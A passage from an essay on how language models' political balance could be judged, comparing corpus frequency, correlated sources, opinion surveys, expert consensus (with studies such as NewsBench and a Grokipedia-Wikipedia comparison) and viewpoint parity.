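If all ten newspapers sent their own engineers, the odds double ten times. They rise from 1 to 4 to 256 to 1 (¼ × 2¹⁰ = 256), a probability of more than 99 percent. If a ministry wrote one article and ordered all ten newspapers to print it, the reader has only one report. The odds double once, to 1 to 2, and the dam is still probably unsafe. (Even this is generous to the article if the ministry built the dam.)

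The corpus contains ten favourable documents in both cases, so frequency does not distinguish them. This matters a great deal for Chinese politics, because much of the crawled text on party institutions shares its wording with state-coordinated media.

Most sources fall somewhere between these extremes, because reporters read one another, attend the same briefings and quote the same officials. Statisticians express this as an effective number of sources. The average of *n* independent estimates, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors of every pair of estimates have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is what one would get from

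*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. A hundred reports with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about two. Adding more reports hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, a million documents are worth no more than a hundred independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) found the same ceiling of about 1/*r* for a method of pooling experts' probabilities.

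The formula describes a plain average, which weights every report equally, just as corpus frequency weights every document equally. If 90 newspapers print a script from the government and ten others investigate for themselves, the average correlation between pairs of reports is about 0.81, which makes the hundred reports worth 1.2 independent ones. Yet a reader who recognises the script has eleven independent sources, the ten investigations and the script itself. The copies add no information, and a reader who simply counts reports loses most of the information in those eleven sources.

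Sources can also be equally correlated for different reasons. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) points out that two doctors may agree because they used the same test results, talked to each other or had the same training. The correlation may be identical in all three cases, although the doctors would behave differently in other circumstances. Dependence can even be useful. If nobody knows whether an instrument works, repeated readings show whether it produces more than noise. Copies of a script provide no such check, because they match whether or not the original is true.

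### When the number of people who agree counts as evidence

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for experts. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and whether it helps to count how many other experts agree with each. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Another is a rumour, which becomes no more credible when more people repeat it.

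Goldman's argument uses Bayes' rule. Let *H* be a claim, *X* the event that the first expert believes it, and *Y* the event that the second does. The two beliefs together multiply the odds of *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The right-hand fraction is what the second expert adds. A blind follower agrees with the first expert whether *H* is true or false, so the fraction is 1/1 and the odds stay where they were. An editor who prints 80 percent of the ministry's true scripts and 80 percent of its false ones also leaves the odds unchanged, because 0.8/0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An editor who prints 80 percent of the true scripts but only 40 percent of the false ones contributes a factor of 2, as much as an independent newspaper in the dam example.

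Agreement among more experts is therefore some evidence if the additional experts would sometimes have noticed that the first was wrong. They might have run their own experiment, or heard the first expert's reasons and looked for flaws. Goldman thinks laypeople can often assume this of scientists, who are expected to criticise one another. When opinion is more evenly divided, however, the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent. Goldman would not advise a layperson to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them, assuming that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

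This example also shows why the argument is hard to apply to a corpus. A program can recognise copied articles, but deciding that one school of thought follows its leaders more slavishly than another takes judgement, and members of that school will dispute it. Learning from one another is not enough to show slavishness, since evolutionary biologists also learn from one another's textbooks.

David Coady rejected Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2006) and gave a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. His most persuasive point is about how people choose whom to follow. Alves and Posselt describe his example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a forecast may know nothing about weather but may know the forecaster's record, so if many sensible people rely on one forecaster, a newcomer has some reason to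 do the same.

The reply works better for a free press than for a directed one. An editor who can choose between news agencies and keeps printing reports from one of them gives readers some evidence that the agency is reliable, but an editor who prints a script under orders does not. Reposts on private websites are harder to interpret, because readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the owner trusted the article, wanted visitors or was afraid to publish anything else.

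Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that no special rule about dependence is needed among people who are equally rational. If one of them checks the other's answer, or at least the other's reliability, their agreement carries some weight. Copying without checking is irrational, which is reason enough to ignore the copied answer. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), answered with a case in which nobody copies anybody. Millions of people determine the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a method that is right 90 percent of the time. One woman uses an equally reliable method based on its head movements and gets the opposite result. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an observer should consider the two answers equally likely, even though millions of rational people hold one and only one woman holds the other.

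Barnett concludes that the weight of an agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. If the observer could have predicted one person's opinion with certainty from the other's, the second opinion adds nothing. This also allows for most of what is right in Coady's reply. A favourable assessment of a source is evidence, but the repetition that follows from it adds none. A newspaper's decision to subscribe to a news agency therefore counts once in the agency's favour, however many of the agency's reports the newspaper prints.

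### Correlated votes and the jury theorem

Defenders of corpus frequency might appeal to the wisdom of crowds, which has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the votes are independent and each voter has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. Defenders could argue that a web corpus has millions of contributors, so its majority view should almost never be wrong.

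Correlation between votes removes this guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability *c* and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the leader and the independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, the expected share of correct votes is 0.6(1 − *c*), which is less than half if *c* exceeds one sixth. Above that value, a very large crowd almost always repeats its leader's mistake and is right only 60 percent of the time, even when most of its members vote independently.

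Secret ballots don't solve the problem, because people who never communicate may still have seen the same misleading evidence. The encyclopedia entry sets out a revised theorem that accounts for this. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, provided that the evidence helps voters more often than it misleads them, but their reliability levels off. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who proved a theorem of this kind, summarise it as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". For example, if the shared evidence points to the truth in seven disputes out of ten and misleads people in the rest, even an unlimited crowd is right only 70 percent of the time.

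A government that controls the media can also choose which evidence people have in common. On questions where it wants to mislead them, its citizens may be right less than half the time, and then a majority vote becomes less accurate as the group grows. If each voter has a 40 percent chance of being right and the votes are otherwise independent, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 percent of the time.

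*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the votes of language models are. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent in a simulation with independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

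Unanimity among sources is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. When the advisers were independent, they were unanimously wrong about once in twenty million questions. With a moderate correlation (0.5 between the hidden variables that determined their answers), they were unanimously wrong about once in 66 questions. The same caution applies to panels of LLM graders, including the six that Messing used to compare answers in Chinese and English. However, Kohli's figure comes from a different task and may not carry over to them.

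All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. The question of whether a dam is safe has one, but many political disputes are largely about values, and the theorem does not apply to those. Frequency might still matter in those disputes as a way of representing what people want. Copying is no objection to that use, since a voter who blindly follows a party leader still gets a full vote.

### Documents, people and opinion surveys

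Because some people write far more than others, a corpus is a poor record of public opinion. Suppose 600 people in a town of 1,000 support a new road and write one post each, while the 400 opponents write five each. Supporters are 60 percent of the town but produce 23 percent of the posts. The corpus also leaves out everyone who never writes in public.

One response is to count people instead of text. Researchers would survey a population, and the model's answers should have the same distribution as the population's. If 60 percent of people support a policy, the model should give the supportive answer 60 percent of the time when asked the survey question repeatedly. A government can't raise its share of the survey answers just by printing more copies of an article.

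The method for measuring this goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which measures how far this probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the human distribution. For a question with *N* answers, the agreement score is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1). If everyone in the survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chooses the next answer scores 0.67 and one that always chooses "not at all" scores 0.

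On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models post-trained with human feedback generally agreed with the public less than base models did, and their answers moved toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One such model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. It scored 0.66 for agreement with very conservative Americans and 0.71 with very liberal ones, while the base model davinci scored 0.77 with both.

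This gives some support to corpus frequency as a standard, because the models closest to the raw corpus were also the closest to public opinion and the least one-sided. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the answers never scores below 0.5 on any question, so some of the base models' advantage may come from having no clear answer. The models are also several generations old.

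Durmus and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to surveys from many countries, and Suh and colleagues (2025) and Jahanparast and colleagues (2026) have continued this line of research. However, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that nobody in this literature argues that the distribution of human opinion is neutral. Santurkar and colleagues offered their test as a way to find out whose opinions a model reflects. They warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, since a perfect match would include people's racist views.

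Matching a distribution also does little to give an individual user a balanced answer. If a model supports a policy in 60 percent of conversations and opposes it in 40 percent, its answers are representative on average, but everyone who asks once gets a one-sided reply. A model can avoid this by describing both positions and how many people hold each, but it is then reporting the distribution of opinion rather than matching it.

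The choice of population is at least as difficult. A survey about Crimea would produce very different results in Russia and in Ukraine. If a developer pools several countries by population, the largest dominates. Taiwan's 23 million people would make up less than 2 percent of a combined survey with mainland China, even on the question of Taiwan's status. Grouping people by language is no better, since English is spoken in countries with little else in common politically. A developer could match the population of each user's country, but then a model could meet the standard by praising the Chinese government in China and criticising it in the United States. Developers would be aiming for the kind of difference between languages that Waight and colleagues treat as a sign of state influence.

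Censorship is a further problem for any survey, because people may hide their opinions from an interviewer. Even sincere answers depend on what people have been able to read. A government that fills newspapers with its own views for thirty years can change survey results by changing what readers think. Those readers' opinions are then correlated for the same reason that votes based on shared evidence are.

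This is not a reason for developers to disregard these opinions. Everyone's views have causes, including schooling and commercial television, and it would be condescending to treat the citizens of unfree countries as mere products of propaganda. Sincere opinions count, wherever they came from, when the purpose is to represent people. But agreement among people who have heard only their government's side adds little to the government's own word as evidence that its claims are true.

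### Leaving the corpus alone

Building a corpus requires editorial decisions, contrary to the remaining premise that a developer who accepts the corpus as it is makes none. Somebody decides which crawls, languages and years to include, which pages to reject as spam and which publishers to pay for access.

Even with a fixed set of documents, someone has to decide what to count. If the script printed by the 90 newspapers has 500 words and each article from the ten that investigate has 1,500, the script's side has 90 percent of the articles, 75 percent of the words, and 9 percent of the distinct texts. All three figures are frequencies, and nothing in the corpus makes one the right choice. Training adjusts a model token by token, so a developer who takes no action weights the two sides roughly by their share of words. Removing exact duplicates, as many developers do for reasons unrelated to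 politics, brings the weighting much closer to the share of distinct texts.

A defender of the standard could accept this and still fairly distinguish general rules from political selection. A rule that counts identical articles once applies equally to a government's scripts, a campaign group's press releases and agency reports in a free press, and an employee can apply it without knowing what any of them are about. Choosing weights according to which side an article supports leaves far more room for the employee's own politics. This distinction supports using general rules to decide what goes into a corpus, but it doesn't support keeping every copy, because a rule that reduces the effect of copying can also be general.

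Nor would a general rule affect everyone equally. Counting identical articles once costs a government that scripts its newspapers much more than it costs newspapers that write their own reports. That alone doesn't make the rule partisan, any more than a speed limit is unfair to people who drive fast. (How well reweighting methods work in practice is a separate question.)

Adopting corpus frequency as the official standard of balance would also encourage flooding, because a government could change what counted as balanced by publishing more. Waight and colleagues conclude that states and other powerful institutions already have stronger incentives to use media control to try to shape what models produce. A developer who promised not to correct for volume would strengthen those incentives further.

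The worry about editors' politics remains valid despite these objections, because developers have political views that can influence how they correct a corpus. But leaving a corpus flooded with one-sided text gives more political influence over the model to whoever published the most.

### Questions that frequency can answer

Frequency remains useful when the question is about the text itself. If a user asks what Russian state outlets usually call the events of 2014 in Crimea, the most common wording in those outlets is the correct answer. Historians can use counts to date when a phrase entered official language. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of a slogan is also better able to recognise it as a slogan.

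Counts can also help a model report which views are common, as long as the answer specifies where. Readers can check a claim that most articles in Chinese party newspapers take a certain position. A claim that most people agree with it needs a survey, and even a good survey may not settle the question in a country where people can't speak freely. A view that appears in only two documents out of a million may be a fringe opinion, or it may be a popular one that censors have removed.

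How often a claim appears has some value as evidence that it is true, once a developer or reader knows where the reports came from. If ten newspapers each sent their own engineers to inspect a dam and all reported that it was safe, that is a good reason to think it is. A model can accurately report that Chinese state newspapers call China a democracy and that the central government scripts many of their articles. Whether China is a democracy depends on what "democracy" means and on how China's government works, and counting more of these articles will not help with either question.

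## Expert consensus as the standard of balance

The standard of expert consensus weights each view in proportion to its support among qualified people, instead of counting articles about the subject. If nearly all toxicologists think a pesticide is harmful, a chatbot should say so and give the few dissenters a sentence at most, however many web pages call the pesticide safe. If toxicologists are evenly divided, it should describe both positions at about the same length.

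### False balance in journalism

This standard addresses a problem that journalists faced long before chatbots existed. If 99 out of 100 scientists agree on a question and a reporter quotes one of them and one critic, readers will think the question is far more open than it is, even though the report seems fair and the reporter doesn't have to judge the science.

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of such false balance, analysed how four leading American newspapers (the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post) covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They concluded that the norm of balanced reporting had helped to separate public discussion from scientific discussion. Maxwell Boykoff told ScienceBlog that by giving opposing views equal time, the newspapers had "significantly downplayed scientific understanding"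 of the human role in warming.

Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepted that coverage of the science had a false-balance problem, but objected that the study mixed up what the science says with what people ought to do about it. In one passage, the study measured the coverage against scientists' general agreement that "mandatory and immediate action" was necessary. Climate scientists are experts on whether emissions warm the planet, but whether governments should force people to cut emissions also depends on how much cost and compulsion people will accept. Giving equal space to supporters and opponents of a carbon tax is therefore not the same mistake as giving equal space to people who deny the warming.

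The BBC had a similar problem. The BBC Trust, its governing body, commissioned the geneticist Steve Jones to examine the broadcaster's science programmes and published the results in its *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). Jones praised the coverage overall but thought that editors sometimes applied the impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". The examples were the safety of the MMR vaccine, the safety of genetically modified crops, and man-made climate change. According to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage*, Jones called the climate coverage a "microcosm of false balance".

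The Trust agreed that opinion and evidence should not get equal weight, but added that programmes should still scrutinise research and include critics, since, in Jones's words, "the expert is sometimes wrong". BBC management also cautioned that some science stories justify a range of views, including those of non-experts, because of their social, political or cultural context. The guidelines changed, but Ponsford (2014), in *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'*, reported Jones's complaint that BBC News was still making the same mistakes.

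The review also gives a reason for journalists not to defer to experts too readily, since they can easily end up deferring to a university's publicity office instead. Researchers at Imperial College London analysed the BBC's science coverage in alternate weeks over two summers. Contributors made cautionary comments about scientific claims in only a minority of cases. Three quarters of broadcast news items about research concerned stories for which the researchers' institution had issued a press release, although this doesn't prove that the BBC copied the releases.

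### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia's rule is the most widely used version of the standard. It requires editors to represent, fairly and in proportion, the significant views that reliable sources have published. A view's weight depends on its prominence in those sources, not on how many editors or members of the public hold it. Editors give a majority view most of the space and describe significant minority views, saying who holds them. They may leave the view of a tiny minority out of a general article, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't treat its shape as an open question.

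To apply the rule, editors decide which sources are reliable on the subject, establish what those sources say, and then divide the space. Since 2018 the English Wikipedia has kept a list that sorts frequently discussed sources into five categories of reliability. Editors set the ratings by public discussion. They must still apply the ordinary rules to well-rated sources, and they can sometimes use poorly rated ones.

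Suppose a thousand web pages discuss a pesticide. Nine hundred repeat the manufacturer's press release, which calls it safe, and 95 are blog posts that call it poison. The other five are independent reviews by toxicologists, four of which find harm and one of which finds none. Weighted by corpus frequency, the safety claim gets about 90 percent. An editor who follows the due-weight rule sets aside the press release and the blogs and starts from the five reviews. If the manufacturer publishes ten thousand more copies of the press release, the safety claim's frequency rises to 99 percent, but its due weight stays the same.

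How well the rule works depends on the people who apply it. Atlantic Council researchers found that Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited sites from the Pravda network. The rule also moves much of the political argument from the articles to the list of sources, because the choice of which newspapers count as reliable largely determines what the articles will say.

### The argument for deferring to experts

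The case for using expert consensus as the standard assumes that experts are right about their subject more often than the public or the corpus, that non-experts can find out what experts think, and that the question has an answer that knowledge of the subject helps to find. If all three assumptions hold, a developer can correct a one-sided corpus without relying on anyone's political preferences, including the developer's own.

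The share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true. If a hundred experts judge independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, then after a 60 to 40 split the odds that the majority is right are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. Nobody should be that confident after such a split, because real experts share data and training, and a large disagreement suggests that the evidence is ambiguous. It is better to treat a view's weight as the space and prominence it gets in an answer, and to say separately how sure the experts are.

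### When experts are likely to be right

Whether experts outperform other people depends heavily on the task, according to research summarised in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). Kahneman and Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy if the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Shanteau had reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Tetlock found in 2005 that expertise tends to fail in long-range political prediction, but later work found that forecasters who used structured methods and regularly checked their accuracy did much better.

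Political questions differ in how much experts can learn from outcomes. A statistician who estimates turnout learns the true figure after every election. A commentator who predicts that sanctions will topple a government within twenty years may never learn much from the outcome, since the government could fall for other reasons. A chatbot that gives the sanctions forecast the same weight as the turnout estimate, because both come from professors, applies the standard of expert consensus badly.

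The research also suggests how to test expertise without first deciding who is right. Forecasters can state probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, and an examiner can score them by the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to ten events, nine of which happen, scores 0.09, while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The examiner doesn't need to share the forecaster's politics or even understand the theory behind the forecasts. But a good record on elections may not carry over to a question such as whether a ruling party has become authoritarian.

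### Experts who cannot dissent

In August 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy, with Stalin's backing, endorsed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of Mendelian genetics, and many geneticists lost their posts. A survey of Soviet biologists the following year would have found strong support for Lysenko. The biologists were qualified and their consensus was easy to identify, but it was very weak evidence that Lysenko was right, because they would have had to endorse his view whether or not it was true.

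The same applies to political scientists in a country where calling the government autocratic can end a career. A developer who adopted their consensus would bring state influence back into the model. Censors care about some subjects much more than others, so excluding every expert from an unfree country would be an overreaction. A Chinese consensus on the properties of a superconductor, for example, is as informative as any other.

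One practical test of an expert consensus is whether anyone in the profession has published the opposite conclusion and kept their job. Another is whether experts abroad with access to the same evidence agree. Foreign experts may have political motives of their own and often know the country less well, so their agreement is most persuasive when they come from several countries with different interests. If no group of experts can both see the evidence and speak freely, no informative consensus exists.

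### Professions with a political leaning

Experts who are free to speak can also share a political outlook. American academics, for instance, are well to the left of the public. This may influence which questions they study and how closely they check a result they dislike. People on the other side then have reason to suspect that "expert consensus" means the consensus of their opponents.

A shared political leaning weakens a consensus more when the evidence leaves more room for judgment. Physicists' votes have no plausible effect on the measured mass of the electron, whereas the estimated effect of a minimum wage on employment depends on many choices about data and method. Conclusions are easier to trust when they go against a profession's own politics. If left-voting economists find that rent control reduces the supply of housing, their politics can't explain the finding. Studies that political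 opponents design together are also easier to trust, because both sides agree on the method before either knows the result.

None of this requires a profession to share the public's politics. If it did, the weight of evidence about vaccines would depend on how doctors vote.

### Choosing the experts and the sources

Someone has to decide who counts as qualified, and that person's judgement can reintroduce the bias that the standard was supposed to remove. The treatment of state-funded broadcasters is an example. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that lowers a chatbot's score for citing outlets whose editorial independence a state has compromised. It gives RT, CGTN, Xinhua and Al Jazeera as examples, but treats the BBC, NPR, PBS and Deutsche Welle as independent despite their state funding. The difference between Xinhua and the BBC is real, but many people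 would dispute the inclusion of Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds. Classifications also change with events, as happened to Voice of America's parent organisation in 2025.

Goldfarb and colleagues try to avoid circularity by choosing experts for how they reason. Candidates work through a set of cases, some already scored and some ambiguous, and examiners assess how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is rather than whether they reach the expected answer. The researchers favour people whose work regularly exposes their conclusions to challenge, and they build panels with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds. This is better than choosing people who agree with the developer, though the examiners must still decide what counts as disciplined reasoning.

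### Questions that have no experts

Knowledge of a subject can't settle a question that is purely about values. An economist can estimate how many jobs a carbon tax would cost and a climate scientist how much warming it would prevent, but neither has special authority on how many jobs a given amount of warming is worth. Moral philosophers may be better than most people at noticing contradictions in an argument. Unlike election forecasters, however, they have no record of correct answers that an outsider could check. (How to separate the factual and evaluative parts of a question is a later subject.)

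A developer who ignores this limit presents experts' preferences as facts. If 80 percent of criminologists oppose the death penalty, a chatbot can report that figure and what they have found about deterrence. But it shouldn't give opposition four times the weight of support, because much of the criminologists' opposition may rest on moral views.

### An evaluation built on expert judgement

NewsBench, from the AI evaluation organisation Forum AI, is the most developed attempt to test chatbots' balance against expert consensus. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* explains the general method. Of the 3,135 prompts, 1,500 come from places where people discuss politics online, 750 were written by experts, and 885 were generated by the researchers to fill gaps. About 500 prompts change each month to follow the news.

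The researchers interviewed senior journalists, officials and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, then turned their explanations into written rules. A second group of specialists independently applied the rules to chatbots' answers, and a senior expert decided when two specialists disagreed. The researchers used the resulting "gold labels" to tune LLM graders, which then evaluated answers in bulk.

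The researchers measured agreement between specialists with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*, where *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and Forum AI aims for at least 0.67. Forum AI compared the LLM graders with the gold labels using F1, which combines the share of a grader's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The highest possible F1 is also 1.

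| Judgement | Agreement between experts (α) | LLM grader against gold labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Outlet under state control | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Claim true or false | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Answer neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Surprisingly, the experts agreed least about facts, where the case for deferring to them is strongest. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly people read a claim, such as the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council lacks legitimacy. The experts also missed some errors. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had called true but the LLM grader had called false, and found that in 60 percent of cases the grader was right or the claim had an identifiable problem.

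High agreement about neutrality shows only that two people who follow the same rules usually reach the same verdict, which a clear but one-sided rulebook could also achieve. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels. They also found cases of "reasonable pluralism", in which experts disagree deeply. A larger group then considers the case and, if it can't agree, takes a majority vote. In a dispute about values, a majority vote gives no reason to think the resulting label is correct. The researchers plan to record such ambiguity in future instead of settling it by vote.

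The same paper reports that an LLM grader built with the expert rules was much better at identifying bad sources than graders that two coding agents built from a short task description. Its agreement with the experts was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the others. The experts whose labels decided the comparison had used the same rules, so the result shows that a model needs the rules to reproduce the panel's judgements, but not that those judgements are right.

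Wilde and colleagues tested four chatbots, in the versions available on 10 May 2026.

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Lean in non-neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 11.5 | 4.9 to 1 left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 17.0 | 12.7 to 1 left |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 13.9 | 15.5 to 1 left |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 19.0 | 4.2 to 1 right |

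The ratios in the last column cover only answers that failed the neutrality test and leaned clearly left or right in American terms, so a high ratio doesn't mean most of a model's answers are slanted. The factual scores penalise long answers. Grok's claims were false only slightly more often than Gemini's (3.6 percent against 3.1), but Grok made many more of them per answer and so had far fewer answers without an error. The LLM grader also tended to reject true claims, which probably makes all four models look less accurate than they were.

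NewsBench relies only partly on expert consensus, since its rules for neutrality depend on the kind of request. A chatbot passes if it writes a one-sided speech on request, but fails if it refuses to argue for a position or treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one. These rules seem sensible, but Forum AI keeps the full decision procedure and the test prompts private, partly so that companies can't train their models on them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the panel.

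### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' English articles on 1,394 politicians who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023.

Experts had a smaller role in Vlahos and colleagues' study than in NewsBench. Political scientists had already scored parties on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and equality for gay people, and the researchers gave each politician their party's scores. Four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) then rated every article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. Their instructions included a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's. A regression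 then estimated how the ratings varied with each dimension, holding the others constant.

The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the politician's favour. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in a party's economic right-wing score was associated with a 0.22-point rise in Grokipedia's ratings and no clear change in Wikipedia's. Wikipedia was somewhat more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration, while Grokipedia was less favourable to supporters of gay rights. Ideology accounted for 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's, in statistical models that also accounted for differences between the graders.

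A favourable or unfavourable article can be accurate, since some ministers govern well and others commit fraud. Comparing two encyclopedias' articles about the same person controls for this, because the person's record is the same in both. The difference between the encyclopedias is therefore better established than the bias of either one. That difference alone can't show which encyclopedia is closer to the truth, just as comparing Chinese and English answers can't show which is neutral.

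No human readers checked the ratings, and the graders differed in strictness, with Claude rating 25 percent of articles neutral and DeepSeek 87 percent. The four models' overall agreement was 0.40 on Krippendorff's scale, well below Forum AI's threshold. Using Wikipedia's own definition might favour Wikipedia, so the researchers removed it and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. About 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same, which suggests that the wording of the instructions had little effect. But all four models were probably trained on a great deal of Wikipedia, and may have learned from it what a neutral encyclopedia article sounds like.

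### Truthfulness training and political lean

If experts' conclusions agree with one party more often than with the other, a model that follows them will seem to favour that party. An influential early study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), suggested that training for truth does push models to the left. It examined reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that a chatbot learns to give the high-scoring ones. The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements about science, well-known entities and everyday facts, then had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, matched by topic.

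In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further. Political content made up about 2 percent of one collection and less than 1 percent of the others, and the researchers had removed it before this training. They also tested whether superficial wording, such as more frequent negations in false statements, could explain the lean. Such wording may explain it for the everyday facts, which other language models had written, but not for the rest.

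Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, cites this result to argue that models trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The argument about honesty is that denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so a truthful model will contradict that side more often. This is plausible for those two subjects. But Jones's examples of false balance also include genetically modified crops, and many opponents of those crops are environmentalists on the left. Whether a truthful model contradicts one side more often overall depends on which questions people ask.

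Fulay and colleagues' results by topic don't fit Hagendorff's explanation well either. If scientific consensus produced the leftward lean, the lean should have been especially strong on climate change. Adding up the regression coefficients for the truth-trained models gives a leftward gap in score of about 0.07 on climate change but 0.23 on labour unions, where people disagree largely about interests and values. On taxation and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

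Later research offers other explanations but doesn't repeat the experiment. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Meta's Llama preferred words such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma preferred words such as "love", even when both were trained on the same ratings. The difference was already present in the pretrained models. Christian and colleagues didn't test for a left or right lean, but one could pass from a corpus into a reward model in the same way.

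Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) may also change a model's political answers, whatever the examples are about. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four chatbots on political and non-political text and found that both kinds often changed their scores on a standard political questionnaire. They take this as a reason to doubt such questionnaires. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics. Answers with a right-wing emphasis moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice, while those with a left-wing emphasis moved it to the left. Accurate examples can therefore push a model either way, depending on which facts the trainer selects and stresses.

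The finding about size is also uncertain. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that the leftward lean grows with the number of parameters, whereas *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that size had little effect among open chatbots. It also found that base models were close to neutral and that post-training moved them left.

In 2025, Ceron and colleagues still listed the relation between political stance and factuality as future work. A more direct test would be to train reward models from the same base on the same true and false statements, with the labels reversed for half of the models. If truth itself causes the lean, the models trained to score falsehoods higher should move to the right.

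## Equal treatment of opposing viewpoints as the standard of balance

Developers can't use expert consensus to settle questions of value, and people who distrust the experts may not accept it on other questions. Viewpoint parity, which means treating opposing views equally well, avoids both problems because nobody has to decide who is right. For example, a model that jokes about one party's senators should be willing to joke about the other's.

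A model that meets this standard won't write a better speech for a government's view because the government printed a million more copies of an article. Users can also check parity themselves by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the answers. They don't need access to the training corpus, and they don't have to trust the developer's choice of experts.

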